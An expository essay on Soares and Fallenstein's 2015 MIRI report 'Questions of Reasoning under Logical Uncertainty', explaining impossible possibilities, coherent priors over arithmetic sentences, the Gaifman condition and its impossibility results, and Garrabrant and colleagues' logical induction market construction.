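# Soares and Fallenstein's "Questions of Reasoning under Logical Uncertainty" and the Problem It Posed

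## What logical uncertainty is, and what the 2015 report asked

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. Someone who understands every line of a computer program may still not know what it will print, though they could in principle work it out by thinking longer. In January 2015 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein published a technical report, *Questions of Reasoning under Logical Uncertainty*. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies how to make very capable AI systems safe. They wanted to know how a reasoner with limited time and computing power should assign probabilities to consequences it has not yet worked out.

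"Questions of Reasoning under Logical Uncertainty" opens with the example of a black box that has one input chute and two output chutes. A ball goes in, passes through a Rube Goldberg machine (an absurdly complicated chain of levers, ramps and pulleys), and drops out of one of the output chutes. A reasoner may be unsure which chute because she does not know which machine the box contains. Soares and Fallenstein call this environmental uncertainty, and other authors call it empirical uncertainty. It concerns facts about the world that thinking alone cannot settle. Another reasoner is logically uncertain if she has the machine's full plans and understands every part, but cannot tell where the ball will land because the machine is too complicated to trace in the time available. Soares pointed out to a puzzled reader that such a reasoner could even write a program that outputs 0 if the ball lands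 in the top chute and 1 if it lands in the bottom one, and still not know which number it would output.

Soares also used poker to separate environmental from logical uncertainty. A player who does not know which cards the opponent holds is environmentally uncertain, and only seeing the cards will help. A player who knows the cards and the rules, but has not worked out which hands those cards can make, is logically uncertain and can make progress by thinking alone. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) draw the same distinction with a computer whose algorithm the observer knows. She may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see, or because the computer calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, which she has never worked out. Most practical problems involve both kinds of uncertainty.

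The probabilities describe how far the reasoner has got in finding out whether a statement is true. The statement itself is either true or false, just as the ball lands in one chute or the other and the digit is even or odd. In fuzzy logic, by contrast, which the same reader had suggested as a comparison, a statement such as "this man is tall" can be partly true.

### Why ordinary probability theory has no room for it

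The usual tool for handling uncertainty is Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence. To apply it, a reasoner must know how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence, and therefore what each hypothesis implies, as LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty*, a reference entry on an online forum, explains. The black box shows how much this requires. Suppose a reasoner thinks the box equally likely to contain machine M₁ or machine M₂, and then sees the ball leave by the top chute. Bayes' theorem gives

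P(M₁ | top) = P(top | M₁) / [P(top | M₁) + P(top | M₂)],

where the equal starting probabilities have cancelled out. Both machines are deterministic, so each term on the right is either 0 or 1. If M₁ sends the ball to the top chute and M₂ sends it to the bottom, the reasoner should now be certain of M₁. If both send it to the top, she has learned nothing and should stay at one half. A reasoner who has the plans of both machines but cannot trace them does not know which of these cases she is in, and the theorem offers her no third option. Standard probability theory assumes that she does know. The name for this assumption is logical omniscience: the reasoner knows every logical consequence of every hypothesis she entertains.

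Garrabrant and colleagues give a sharper version of the difficulty, which needs no evidence or rival hypotheses. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Calculation alone determines the digits of pi, so if φ is true, it is true in every logically possible situation, including every one in which 1+1=2. In logic, this means that 1+1=2 implies φ. The laws of probability require that P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B, because B is true whenever A is. So P(1+1=2) ≤ P(φ), and a reasoner who is certain that 1+1=2 must be just as certain of φ. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation shows that P(φ) must be 0.

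So a reasoner who obeys the laws of probability has to be certain about the digit, and correct, before doing any calculation. Most people would give a probability of about one in ten, which breaks those laws whatever the digit is. Still, it is hard to see what better answer someone without a computer could give.

Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem at least as far back as 1950, to the statistician I. J. Good, who also proposed weaker consistency rules that a limited reasoner could obey. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another set in 1967. Garrabrant and colleagues credit him and later writers with the idea of suspending the requirement that P(A) ≤ P(B) until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This removes the contradiction, because someone who has not calculated the digit can give φ a probability of one in ten without breaking any rule.

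The relaxed rule also allows her to give it 99 in a hundred. Garrabrant and colleagues make the general complaint that relaxing the law leaves open which probabilities a reasoner should hold when she suspects a connection but cannot yet prove it. Working mathematicians are often in this position. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to put more trust in the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but they could not work out how much more from either Bayes' theorem or Hacking's amendment to the rules.

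### A possibility that turned out to be impossible

To reason about the black box without tracing the machine, one has to take both outcomes seriously, and one of them cannot happen. Soares and Fallenstein call such an outcome an impossible possibility: a state of affairs that is logically impossible but that a limited reasoner cannot yet rule out. The phrase sounds like a contradiction, and a reader told Soares so. (A longer name that avoids the appearance of one is "logically impossible epistemic possibility", an epistemic possibility being anything that a person's present knowledge leaves open.)

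Soares answered with the example of a short Python program that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis using fewer than a googol (10¹⁰⁰) symbols. The hypothesis concerns the points at which the Riemann zeta function equals zero, and it is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The program will report either that it found a proof or that it found none. Anyone who reads the code can understand it completely, but one of the two reports is logically impossible, and in 2015 nobody knew which.

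On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found together with Anthropic's AI model Claude. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement on the Lean community blog, certified a day later that the proof is correct and proves the right statement. The original is 17 million lines long. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the size of the fully exported version as 61,570,595,788 bytes, far less than a googol. A rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines followed on 25 November and passed every check the next day (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

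Soares's program could therefore never have reported "no proof found", assuming that it searched in a formal system about as strong as Lean's and with comparably compact notation. Soares did not specify the system. The case illustrates logical uncertainty rather well. A careful mathematician in 2015 would have been right to give some probability to "no proof found", although that outcome was already impossible. People learned the program's output by reasoning about it rather than by running it, since a search through all strings of symbols in order of length would never reach a proof of this size in practice. A theory of logical uncertainty is meant to describe such reasoning.

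### The report and its two questions

MIRI announced the paper on 9 January 2015, in a notice titled *New report*, as the third of six describing and motivating its research agenda. Two others, on corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's willingness to accept correction) and on decision theory, had already appeared. The paper is mostly a survey, and its abstract promises an introduction to the topic, some historical results and a number of open problems. In announcing it, Soares said that it contained "one very minor new technical result" and referred readers who wanted more mathematics to Paul Christiano's 2014 paper, *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*. He doubted that he and Fallenstein would submit an overview of this kind for peer review. He also made clear that they had not founded the field, which he traced back through George Boole in 1854 to Bernoulli in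 1713. The report posed the problem clearly and gave AI researchers a reason to care about it: a system that rewrites its own code has to predict the behaviour of a program it has not yet run.

Probability theory covers only logically possible worlds. The report starts from a natural fix, which is to include some impossible worlds too, such as one in which the deterministic machine drops the ball into the chute it does not actually use. Soares and Fallenstein saw that this proposal raises two questions.

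1. What exactly are these impossible possibilities?
2. Given some way of reasoning about them, what prior probabilities should a reasoner assign to them? (A prior is a starting assignment, which the reasoner then revises.)

An acceptable answer to the first question must keep some of the logical structure, drop the rest, and specify which is which. If any contradiction counts as a possibility, a reasoner may put probability 1 on "0=1", and then it is hard to maintain that she is reasoning about logic. If no contradiction counts, however hard to find, logical omniscience returns and the exercise has achieved nothing. The second question would remain even after a perfect answer to the first, because a list of the worlds in which the ball lands in the top chute and those in which it lands in the bottom one gives no probability for either until someone assigns weights to the worlds.

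The questions, as posed, cover reasoning of any kind. Soares and Fallenstein found them hard to approach in this general form and, like most earlier researchers, turned to a narrower problem, how to assign probabilities to the sentences of a formal logic. The formal study of this problem goes back to Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), the agenda that the six papers support, calls logical sentences "a useful starting point" but concedes that it is unclear how much of a realistic agent's reasoning they capture. The 2015 report concedes this too, and its fourth section argues that the theory will eventually have to move beyond sentences. A person who wonders whether a plan will work seldom has a sentence of arithmetic in mind, even though she is logically uncertain in much the same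 way as someone who wonders about a digit of pi.

### The logical vocabulary

A formal language is a set of symbols with a grammar precise enough for a program to decide which strings of symbols are sentences. The language of arithmetic has symbols for zero, "the next number after", addition, multiplication, equality, "not", "and", "or", "if … then", "every number" and "some number". Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms in this language. Some of the axioms specify how addition and multiplication work, and the others express the principle of induction: if zero has a property, and whenever a number has the property the next number has it too, then every number has it.

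A proof in PA is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Checking a proof is mechanical, so a program can print the theorems of PA one by one forever. A sentence is refuted when its negation appears on this list. A reasoner watching the list will eventually see many sentences proved or refuted, but she has no general way to tell how long a given sentence will take, or whether it will ever be settled.

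PA is about numbers, but its sentences can express claims about programs. A run of a program that halts is a finite series of states. A number can encode each state, and one larger number can encode the whole series. The claim that a program outputs 0 on a certain input then becomes the arithmetical claim that some number encodes a run of the program that starts from that input and ends in the output 0. In the same way, we can write a sentence that is true if and only if the Rube Goldberg machine drops the ball into the top chute. Whenever a program halts, PA can prove what it outputs, because the record of the run supplies the proof. The length of the work is therefore the reasoner's only obstacle to finding the digits of pi or the result of Soares's search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which must stop once it has tried every string shorter than a googol symbols.

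Kurt Gödel showed that if PA is consistent, there are other sentences that it can neither prove nor refute, however long one reasons within it. Logicians therefore call PA incomplete. For example, suppose a program searches PA's proofs for a contradiction. If PA is consistent, the program runs forever, but PA cannot prove that it does.

A complete theory, by contrast, is a consistent set of sentences that contains, for each sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. One can picture building a complete theory that extends PA by taking a sentence that PA leaves open, adding either it or its negation to the axioms, and repeating this with the next sentence still open. Different choices lead to different complete theories, and there are infinitely many of them. One of these, called true arithmetic, contains exactly the sentences that are true of the ordinary whole numbers.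 Soares thought that the question became more interesting when viewed this way. The reasoner has in mind one particular structure that satisfies the axioms of PA, cannot compute which one it is, and must still choose a prior.

The agenda turns the two questions into technical problems. The first is how a reasoner with limited powers of deduction can approximate a probability distribution over complete theories. The reasoner has to approximate because every complete extension of PA agrees about the 87,653rd digit of pi, so an exact distribution over those theories would give φ a probability of 0 or 1. The second is to find satisfactory priors over logical sentences that such a reasoner can approximate. Incompleteness makes this harder because the prior has to give some probability to the complete extensions of PA, and no program can list the sentences of even one of them.

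## Coherent priors over sentences and the Gaifman condition

The standard answer to the report's first question, what an impossible possibility is, starts from rules for assigning probabilities to sentences. Let P give each sentence of a formal language a number between 0 and 1. P is coherent, relative to a set of axioms such as PA, if it obeys four rules:

1. If the axioms prove A, then P(A) = 1.
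2. If the axioms refute A, then P(A) = 0.
3. If the axioms prove that A and B are equivalent, then P(A) = P(B).
4. For any A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Rule 4 reflects that A can be true either with B or without it. If A implies B, the axioms refute "A and not B", so P(A) = P(A and B), which is at most P(B). Coherence therefore implies the law that caused the trouble over the digit of pi. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives a slightly shorter but equivalent list of rules.

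Yuan also states a theorem, which he believes is Gaifman's, that P is coherent if and only if there is a probability distribution over models of the axioms such that, for every sentence A, P(A) is the chance that A is true in a model drawn at random. A model of the axioms is a structure in which they are true. The sentences true in a model form a complete theory, and every complete theory has a model, so a coherent P is equivalent to a probability distribution over complete theories. If the theories containing A have a total probability of 0.7, then P(A) = 0.7. On this view, as Soares and Fallenstein put it in their agenda, an impossible possibility is any consistent assignment of truth values to all the sentences of the language.

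A coherent P over PA can therefore assign probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 to sentences that PA leaves open, such as the statement that PA is consistent, but it must assign 0 or 1 to claims about the digit of pi or the ball in the box. A limited reasoner can be uncertain about those claims too, so it needs a weaker condition than coherence.

### Keeping whatever looks consistent so far

Soares and Fallenstein suggest that such a reasoner admit any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far, and discard it as soon as she finds a contradiction. Suppose she has proved nothing about two sentences, A and B. She gives their four combinations of truth values the weights in the third column.

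| A | B | Before the proof | After proving "A implies B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| false | true | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| false | false | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| true | false | 0.1 | 0 |

At first P(A) = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and P(B) = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Then she proves that A implies B. The last row contradicts this, so she drops it and divides the other three weights by their sum, 0.9, so that they add up to 1 again. In the dropped row A was true and B was false, so P(A) falls to about 0.22 and P(B) rises to about 0.56. The proof changes both probabilities without settling whether either sentence is true. If she later proves A, only the first row remains and P(B) becomes 1.

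This is ordinary Bayesian updating with a theorem as the evidence. The discarded row was an impossible possibility.

A related proposal limits the sentences a reasoner considers. In *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a short report from a MIRI workshop, Hahn (2013) describes a mathematician who can hold only a finite set S of sentences in memory. She must give two equivalent sentences the same probability only if their equivalence can be proved using only sentences in S. She may therefore doubt a theorem if every proof of it uses sentences outside S.

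Neither proposal specifies where the starting weights, such as 0.2 and 0.3 in the table, should come from. That is the report's second question.

### Demski's prior

In 2012 Abram Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability*, proposed to choose the weights by building a complete theory at random:

1. Draw a sentence from a random grammar that makes long sentences less likely than short ones.
2. If the sentence contradicts those already on the list, throw it away. Otherwise add it to the list.
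3. Repeat forever.

The prior probability of A is the chance that A ends up on the list. A theorem never contradicts anything on the list, so the process eventually draws it and keeps it, and its probability is 1. The process never adds a refutable sentence, so its probability is 0. For any other sentence, the process eventually adds either the sentence or its negation, but never both. The infinite list is therefore a complete theory, and the prior is coherent. Starting the list with the axioms of PA gives a prior over PA's complete extensions. The prior favours simplicity because theories that follow from a few short sentences get more weight than theories that need long ones.

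Nobody can carry out step 2 exactly, because no program can tell in general whether a list of sentences is consistent. Demski's program therefore approximates P(A) by running the process repeatedly, ending each run when it draws A or its negation. After each draw, it searches for contradictions for one unit of time in the first run, two in the second, and so on. Whenever it finds a contradiction, it removes the latest sentence. Its estimate is the proportion of runs that ended with A.

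Every contradiction has a proof of some finite length, so the chance of missing one shrinks towards zero as the time allowance grows. The early runs, which had less time to find contradictions, become a smaller and smaller share of the total, and the estimate converges to P(A). The prior is therefore computably approximable, meaning that a program can print a sequence of numbers that approaches it. The program cannot compute how close it has come, because a list with no contradiction found so far may still contain one that takes much longer to find.

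Sam Eisenstat later devised a variant, described in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, in which step 2 checks only propositional consistency, meaning it looks for contradictions that come from "and", "or" and "not" alone. A program can always detect these with a finite truth table. With a suitable way of updating on proofs, the probabilities still converge to a coherent distribution.

### What else a prior should do

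Coherence allows many different priors, since any distribution over complete theories is coherent. The participants in the December 2013 workshop therefore listed further properties they wanted. The prior should be computable, with a quick way to approximate the effect of a new axiom. As the set S grows to include the whole language, the probabilities should approach a coherent limit that does not depend on the order in which sentences are added. The other two properties concern the probabilities themselves.

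One is that a sentence ℓ symbols long should have probability at least 2^(−ℓ), unless coherence forces its probability to be 0. A ten-symbol sentence, for example, would get at least 1/1024. This minimum stops a reasoner from dismissing a claim that may turn out to be true. Hahn judged that Demski's prior meets this requirement, which makes sense because a short sentence has a fair chance of being drawn first.

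The last property is statistical. If the reasoner learns that 90% of a long series of sentences φ(0), φ(1), …, φ(N) are true, and knows nothing else relevant to them, she should give each one a probability of about 0.9. Most of the discussion at the workshop was about this condition, which proved hard to formalise. Paul Christiano pointed out that Demski's prior seems to violate it.

Hahn's example uses a series of about 10¹⁰⁰ sentences with no logical connections between them. Demski's process is equally likely to draw φ(n) and its negation, so at first each sentence has a probability of one half. If we add the information that exactly 90% of the sentences are true, the process still assigns truth values as if by tossing a fair coin until about 2·10⁹⁹ sentences have values. About half of those, or 10⁹⁹, are false, which is the full 10%, so the remaining 8·10⁹⁹ sentences must all be true.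 The overall proportion is correct, but the process tends to reach short sentences first, so φ(0) gets its value during the coin-tossing stage and keeps a probability of about 0.5. The same happens to φ(c) for any huge number c that has a short description. Demski's prior thus treats simple cases as likely exceptions to a statistical trend only because they are simple. The workshop produced several ideas for a repair but no finished proposal.

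### Learning a general law from its instances

Mathematicians also gain confidence in a general claim by checking cases. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, looks more credible after a computer has confirmed it for a very long list of even numbers. The Gaifman condition is a requirement on how a prior treats such claims:

P(every number has F) = lim P(F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)), as n → ∞.

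Coherence guarantees only that the left side is no greater than the right. To see how they can differ, suppose that a reasoner divides her probability among three kinds of complete theory:

- 0.3 goes to theories in which every number has F.
- 0.6 goes to theories in which some particular number, such as 12 or 5,000,000, lacks F.
- 0.1 goes to theories that contain F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on without end, and also contain "some number lacks F".

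Theories of the last kind are consistent, though they look contradictory. A proof can use only finitely many sentences, and no finite set of instances rules out a counterexample among later numbers. The models of these theories contain "nonstandard" numbers that come after all of 0, 1, 2, …, and the counterexample is one of those.

In this case the left side of the formula is 0.3 and the right side is 0.4. As the reasoner checks one number after another and F always holds, the 0.6 shrinks towards 0, and her probability that every number has F rises towards 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. Under the Gaifman condition the 0.1 would have to be 0, and her probability would rise towards 1. Demski's prior does not meet the condition, because the process may draw "some number lacks F" early on, and no instance it draws later can remove that sentence from the list.

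No coherent prior over PA can satisfy both the Gaifman condition and another natural requirement, non-dogmatism, which forbids a probability of 0 or 1 for any sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. The sentence "PA is consistent" can be written as "every number n fails to encode a proof of 0=1 from the axioms of PA". PA can check any given n and, assuming that PA is consistent, will prove that n does not encode such a proof. Every instance therefore has probability 1, as does every finite conjunction of instances. The limit of these probabilities is also 1, so the Gaifman condition requires P(PA is consistent) = 1. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so a non-dogmatic prior must give this sentence a probability below 1.

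Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, kept the Gaifman condition and weakened non-dogmatism. Strong non-dogmatism gives a positive probability to every sentence that has a model, because no evidence can raise a prior of 0. Their weaker form, named after the mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, requires this only for sentences that have a *separating* model. Roughly, in a separating model every false generalisation has a counterexample that the language can name. For the natural numbers the names are 0, 1, 2 and so on, so a model is not separating if some generalisation fails in it only at nonstandard numbers. "PA is inconsistent" has models in which the axioms of PA hold, but none of them is separating, so the prior may give it 0.

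Hutter and colleagues prove that some prior meets both the Gaifman condition and this weaker principle if the language has countably many symbols. They also prove that a prior meets both if and only if it lets a reasoner learn from instances, meaning that the probability of every general claim with a separating model approaches 1 as confirmed instances accumulate.

### The price

However, no program can approximate such a prior over PA. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that if P is coherent over PA and meets the Gaifman condition, then P(A) = 1 for every sentence A that is true of the ordinary whole numbers and P(A) = 0 for every false one, which leaves no uncertainty about arithmetic.

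Their proof starts with simple sentences and works up to complicated ones. The first case is "some number has F", where a program can check F for any given number. If this is true, PA can prove it from an example, so its probability is 1. If it is false, PA can prove for each number that it lacks F. The Gaifman condition then gives "no number has F" probability 1, so the original sentence gets 0. The next case is "there is an x such that, for every y, …". P already gives probability 1 to true sentences of the simpler kind and 0 to false ones. If the new sentence is true, some particular value of x makes the rest true, so the rest gets 1 and so does the whole sentence. If it is false, every value of x makes the rest false, so each resulting sentence gets 0. Any finite number of these joined by "or" also gets 0, and by the Gaifman condition so does the whole sentence. The same step works for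 every higher level of complexity.

Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic (with each sentence represented by a code number). Suppose a program could print estimates that converge to P. Arithmetic can describe what programs do, so some formula would express "this program's estimates for sentence number x converge to 1". That formula would pick out exactly the true sentences, which Tarski proved impossible. Therefore, no program can print estimates that converge to P.

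Gaifman and Marc Snir accepted this in 1982. They wanted to study uncertainty about the physical world and treated arithmetic as settled, so they required only that a formula define the probabilities of basic empirical sentences. Their approach does not help with logical uncertainty, where arithmetic itself is in doubt.

Perhaps a prior could instead meet a weaker requirement, satisfying the Gaifman condition for Π₁ sentences only. A Π₁ sentence has the form "every number has F", where a program can check F for each number. Goldbach's conjecture and "PA is consistent" are both Π₁. PA proves every instance of a true Π₁ sentence, so a reasoner who learns from instances should end up giving every true Π₁ sentence probability 1. A Π₂ sentence is one step more complex. It has the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a program can check the rest. The twin prime conjecture, that beyond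 every number there is another pair of primes that differ by two, is Π₂.

Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in July 2013 that this has a serious drawback too. In their report, which MIRI released in December 2014, they assume that a program can approximate the probabilities in the limit, that the limiting probability of every true Π₁ sentence is 1, and that the limiting probabilities have some plausible coherence properties, which can be much weaker than the four rules. It follows that some short true Π₂ sentences get arbitrarily low limiting probabilities.

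Sentences of the form "program p halts on every input", which are Π₂, show why. If p does not halt on input 7, then "p never halts on input 7" is a true Π₁ sentence and has a limiting probability of 1. It contradicts "p halts on every input", so that sentence must get 0. (This step assumes only a very weak form of coherence, that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive sentences add up to at most 1.) Now suppose that every true sentence of the form "p halts on every input" had a limiting probability of at least 0.1. By checking whether the estimates settled near 0 or stayed near or above 0.1, a program could eventually determine whether any given p halts on every input, perhaps after revising its answer finitely many times. A standard theorem of computability theory rules this out. So some true sentence of this form must get less than 0.1, and the same argument works for any threshold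 above 0.

A refinement of the argument shows that at least one true Π₂ sentence gets probability exactly 0, which violates non-dogmatism. Garrabrant and colleagues state that no computably approximable prior can be non-dogmatic, learn Π₁ sentences from their instances, and be coherent even in a very weak sense. They add that a computably approximable prior with a fully coherent limit cannot learn Π₁ sentences from their instances, whether or not it is dogmatic.

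### How much computability remains

Dropping the Gaifman condition restores some computability. Mercier and colleagues warn, however, that the condition follows from the other rules if one considers only models whose numbers are exactly 0, 1, 2, …. They therefore define their weaker framework, which is coherence over PA with no further condition, by what PA can prove. Theorems get probability 1, and when PA proves that two sentences exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

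In this framework, Soares and Fallenstein construct priors that a program can approximate in the limit. They first extend PA to a single complete theory, adding each sentence in turn unless the theory so far refutes it. That theory gives every sentence probability 0 or 1, so evidence can't change its probabilities. Averaging several such theories produces a prior that can respond to evidence. Demski's process, started from the axioms of PA, had already produced a prior of this kind that was both approximable and non-dogmatic.

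Mercier and colleagues also prove that no coherent prior over PA is computable. No program can even produce lower bounds that converge to all of the prior's probabilities, or upper bounds that do. Either kind of bound would be enough to compute the prior, because P(A) = 1 − P(not A), so a lower bound for "not A" gives an upper bound for A, and vice versa. If the prior were computable, a program could go through the sentences in order, always choosing a truth value that keeps the probability of all its choices together above 0. It would then list a complete extension of PA, which no program can do.

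They conclude that a prior approximable only in the limit is useless to a finite reasoner, who never knows whether the current estimate is anywhere near the final value. They suggest instead assigning probabilities to sets of sentences that need not be consistent, and requiring that someone who has learned both A and "A implies B" be certain of B. Soares and Fallenstein are more hopeful about approximation. In their agenda, they treat the gradual refinement of a logical prior as a small version of the whole problem of logical uncertainty.

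A reader of the 2015 report raised a similar worry about its list of desirable properties. An uncomputable prior can have a property that none of its approximations share, so he argued that researchers should test the limit of the entire algorithm, including how it responds to new deductions. Soares agreed about the algorithm, but he regarded the properties as a test of whether an idea was worth pursuing, and he expected researchers to develop the prior and its approximation together. The impossibility results partly support him, because they show which combinations of properties are not worth looking for.

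Passing the test guarantees little, however. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program that, on input 7, cannot output both 0 and 1. A reasoner could be 100% sure of both outputs until she finished running the program, then correct herself, and still be coherent in the limit.

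## Logical induction as a partial answer

Because coherence in the limit guarantees so little, Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI began asking in 2015 and 2016 how probabilities should improve while a reasoner is still finding proofs. They had previously asked which prior over complete theories to approximate.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, explain why. They count Demski's prior and the 2015 report among the proposals whose probabilities converge to those of a logically omniscient reasoner. Faster convergence is not the only task left, because in the limit every question that a computation can settle has probability 0 or 1. If 25% of the statements in a class have turned out true, a sensible quick estimate for another statement in that class is about 0.25, which the limiting probabilities do not provide. Garrabrant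 and colleagues therefore give a program limited time for each sentence in a long series and ask whether its probabilities approach the right value as the series goes on.

### Frequencies and logical relations

Their test case comes from Benford's law, which says that in many naturally occurring collections of numbers, the proportion starting with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For the digit 1, this is about 30.1%. The powers of 3 provably follow the law, but some are so large that nobody can hope to find their first digit. The test uses a series of powers of 3 that begins with 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, and whose third member is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. A program passes the Benford test if the probability it assigns to the nth member starting with 1 approaches 0.301 as n grows.

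A programmer could pass the test by typing in the answer, so a general version covers every series of sentences that looks random to programs with limited time. In such a series, no time-limited program can pick out a subseries whose proportion of true sentences strays further from some value p than it would if flips of a weighted coin had decided which were true. The test requires probabilities that approach p on every such series. The algorithm that passes it looks for a simple class of sentences containing the one in question and checks how often earlier members were true. It also looks for subclasses with a different rate, which would suggest that the class is too broad. However, it is not designed to satisfy the laws of probability, even in the limit.

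Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, worked on logical relations instead. They wanted a reasoner who knows that a program cannot output both 0 and 1 to give the two outputs probabilities that add up to at most 1, even before she has time to run it. The definition concerns a sequence of approximations M₁, M₂, … and series of sentences that are quickly computable, meaning that a program can write down the nth sentence in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of n, up to a constant). The approximations are inductively coherent if they meet three conditions:

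1. The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
2. If each sentence in a quickly computable series provably implies the next, then Mₙ(φₙ) converges.
3. If three such series are related so that, for every n, exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is provably true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) approaches 1.

Because the subscripts match, the nth approximation must nearly respect the relation between the nth sentences, even if the length of the shortest proof of that relation grows far faster than n. To meet the conditions, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues modified Demski's process so that it draws random programs, each of which prints a list of sentences, and accepts or rejects each list as a whole. A single draw can then add an infinite series of theorems. But they had no reason to expect this method to give a probability of 10% to the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is a 7.

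MIRI's 2016 announcement *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports that its researchers could achieve either property alone but found it "difficult to get both at once". The methods for one half did not seem to help with the other. For the frequency half, the announcement cites a later paper on online learning and treats the Benford test as a limited early version. About six months later, MIRI's *New paper* announced logical induction, which grew out of Garrabrant's attempts to combine the two.

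### Probabilities as prices

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had defended the laws of probability with the idea of a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person accepts as fair but that together are certain to lose her money. This standard is too strict for a limited reasoner. A bookmaker who has calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi can take money from anyone who has not, so only a logically omniscient person is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the standard in two ways. They consider only betting strategies that a fast program can produce, and they object only if such a strategy can win without limit. Their definition has four ingredients:

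- A *deductive process* produces theorems over time. By day n it has produced a finite set Dₙ, and these sets never shrink. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.
- A *market* gives each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1 on each day n. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 60 cents represents a probability of 60%. Anyone may buy or sell at that price.
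- A *trader* chooses a strategy each day for buying and selling shares in response to the prices so far. The orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot cause a sudden jump. An efficiently computable trader produces its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.
- A *plausible world* on day n is an assignment of truth values to all sentences that makes everything in Dₙ true and respects "and", "or" and "not". Many of these worlds are impossible, but the theorems so far do not reveal it. They play the part of the 2015 report's impossible possibilities.

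On each day, the trader's cash and shares have a value in every plausible world. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound, so that its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a computable market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

Suppose a fast program writes an endless series of theorems with long proofs, and the market keeps pricing each new one at 60 cents. A trader buys one share and waits for the deductive process to prove the sentence. The share is then worth $1 in every plausible world. The trader has gained 40 cents and buys a share in the next new theorem. After a hundred rounds it has gained $40. It never holds more than one unproved share, so it never risks more than 60 cents. Because its gains grow without limit while its risk stays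 bounded, the market is not a logical inductor.

If the trader bought a share every day instead of waiting for proofs, and the proofs took longer and longer to arrive, unproved shares would pile up. With 1,000 outstanding, there might be a plausible world in which all of them are worthless, giving the trader a paper loss of $600, and this loss could keep growing. The trader's possible losses would then have no fixed limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

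A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. PA may prove "φ or ψ" without proving either part. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

### An algorithm that meets the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process by giving an algorithm that constructs one:

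1. List all efficiently computable traders. The algorithm does this by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and cancelling the trades of any program that overruns.
2. Make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Each copy scales down its orders so that it can never lose more than its budget in any plausible world. If a trader exploits the market, its possible losses have a limit, so a copy with a large enough budget exploits the market too.
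3. Combine all the copies into one large trader. The copy of trader number k with a budget of b dollars trades at 2^(−k−b) times its normal size.
4. Each day, set prices at which the combined trader's orders for day n can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

The combined trader can lose at most $2, because the sum of b·2^(−k−b) over all k and b is 2. If any one copy could gain without limit, the combined trader could too, since it receives a fixed fraction of that copy's gains. But step 4 limits the combined trader's total gains to ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which never exceeds $1, so neither it nor any trader on the list can exploit the market.

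Step 4 looks circular, because the orders depend on the prices and the prices have to be chosen to suit the orders. A hypothetical rule that adjusts all the prices at once shows that suitable prices exist. The rule raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping the price between $0 and $1. The orders vary continuously with the prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this rule. At those prices, the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, and neither kind of trade can make a profit. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to these.

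### What every logical inductor learns

Most theorems about logical inductors are proved by showing that a trader could exploit the market if it lacked some good property.

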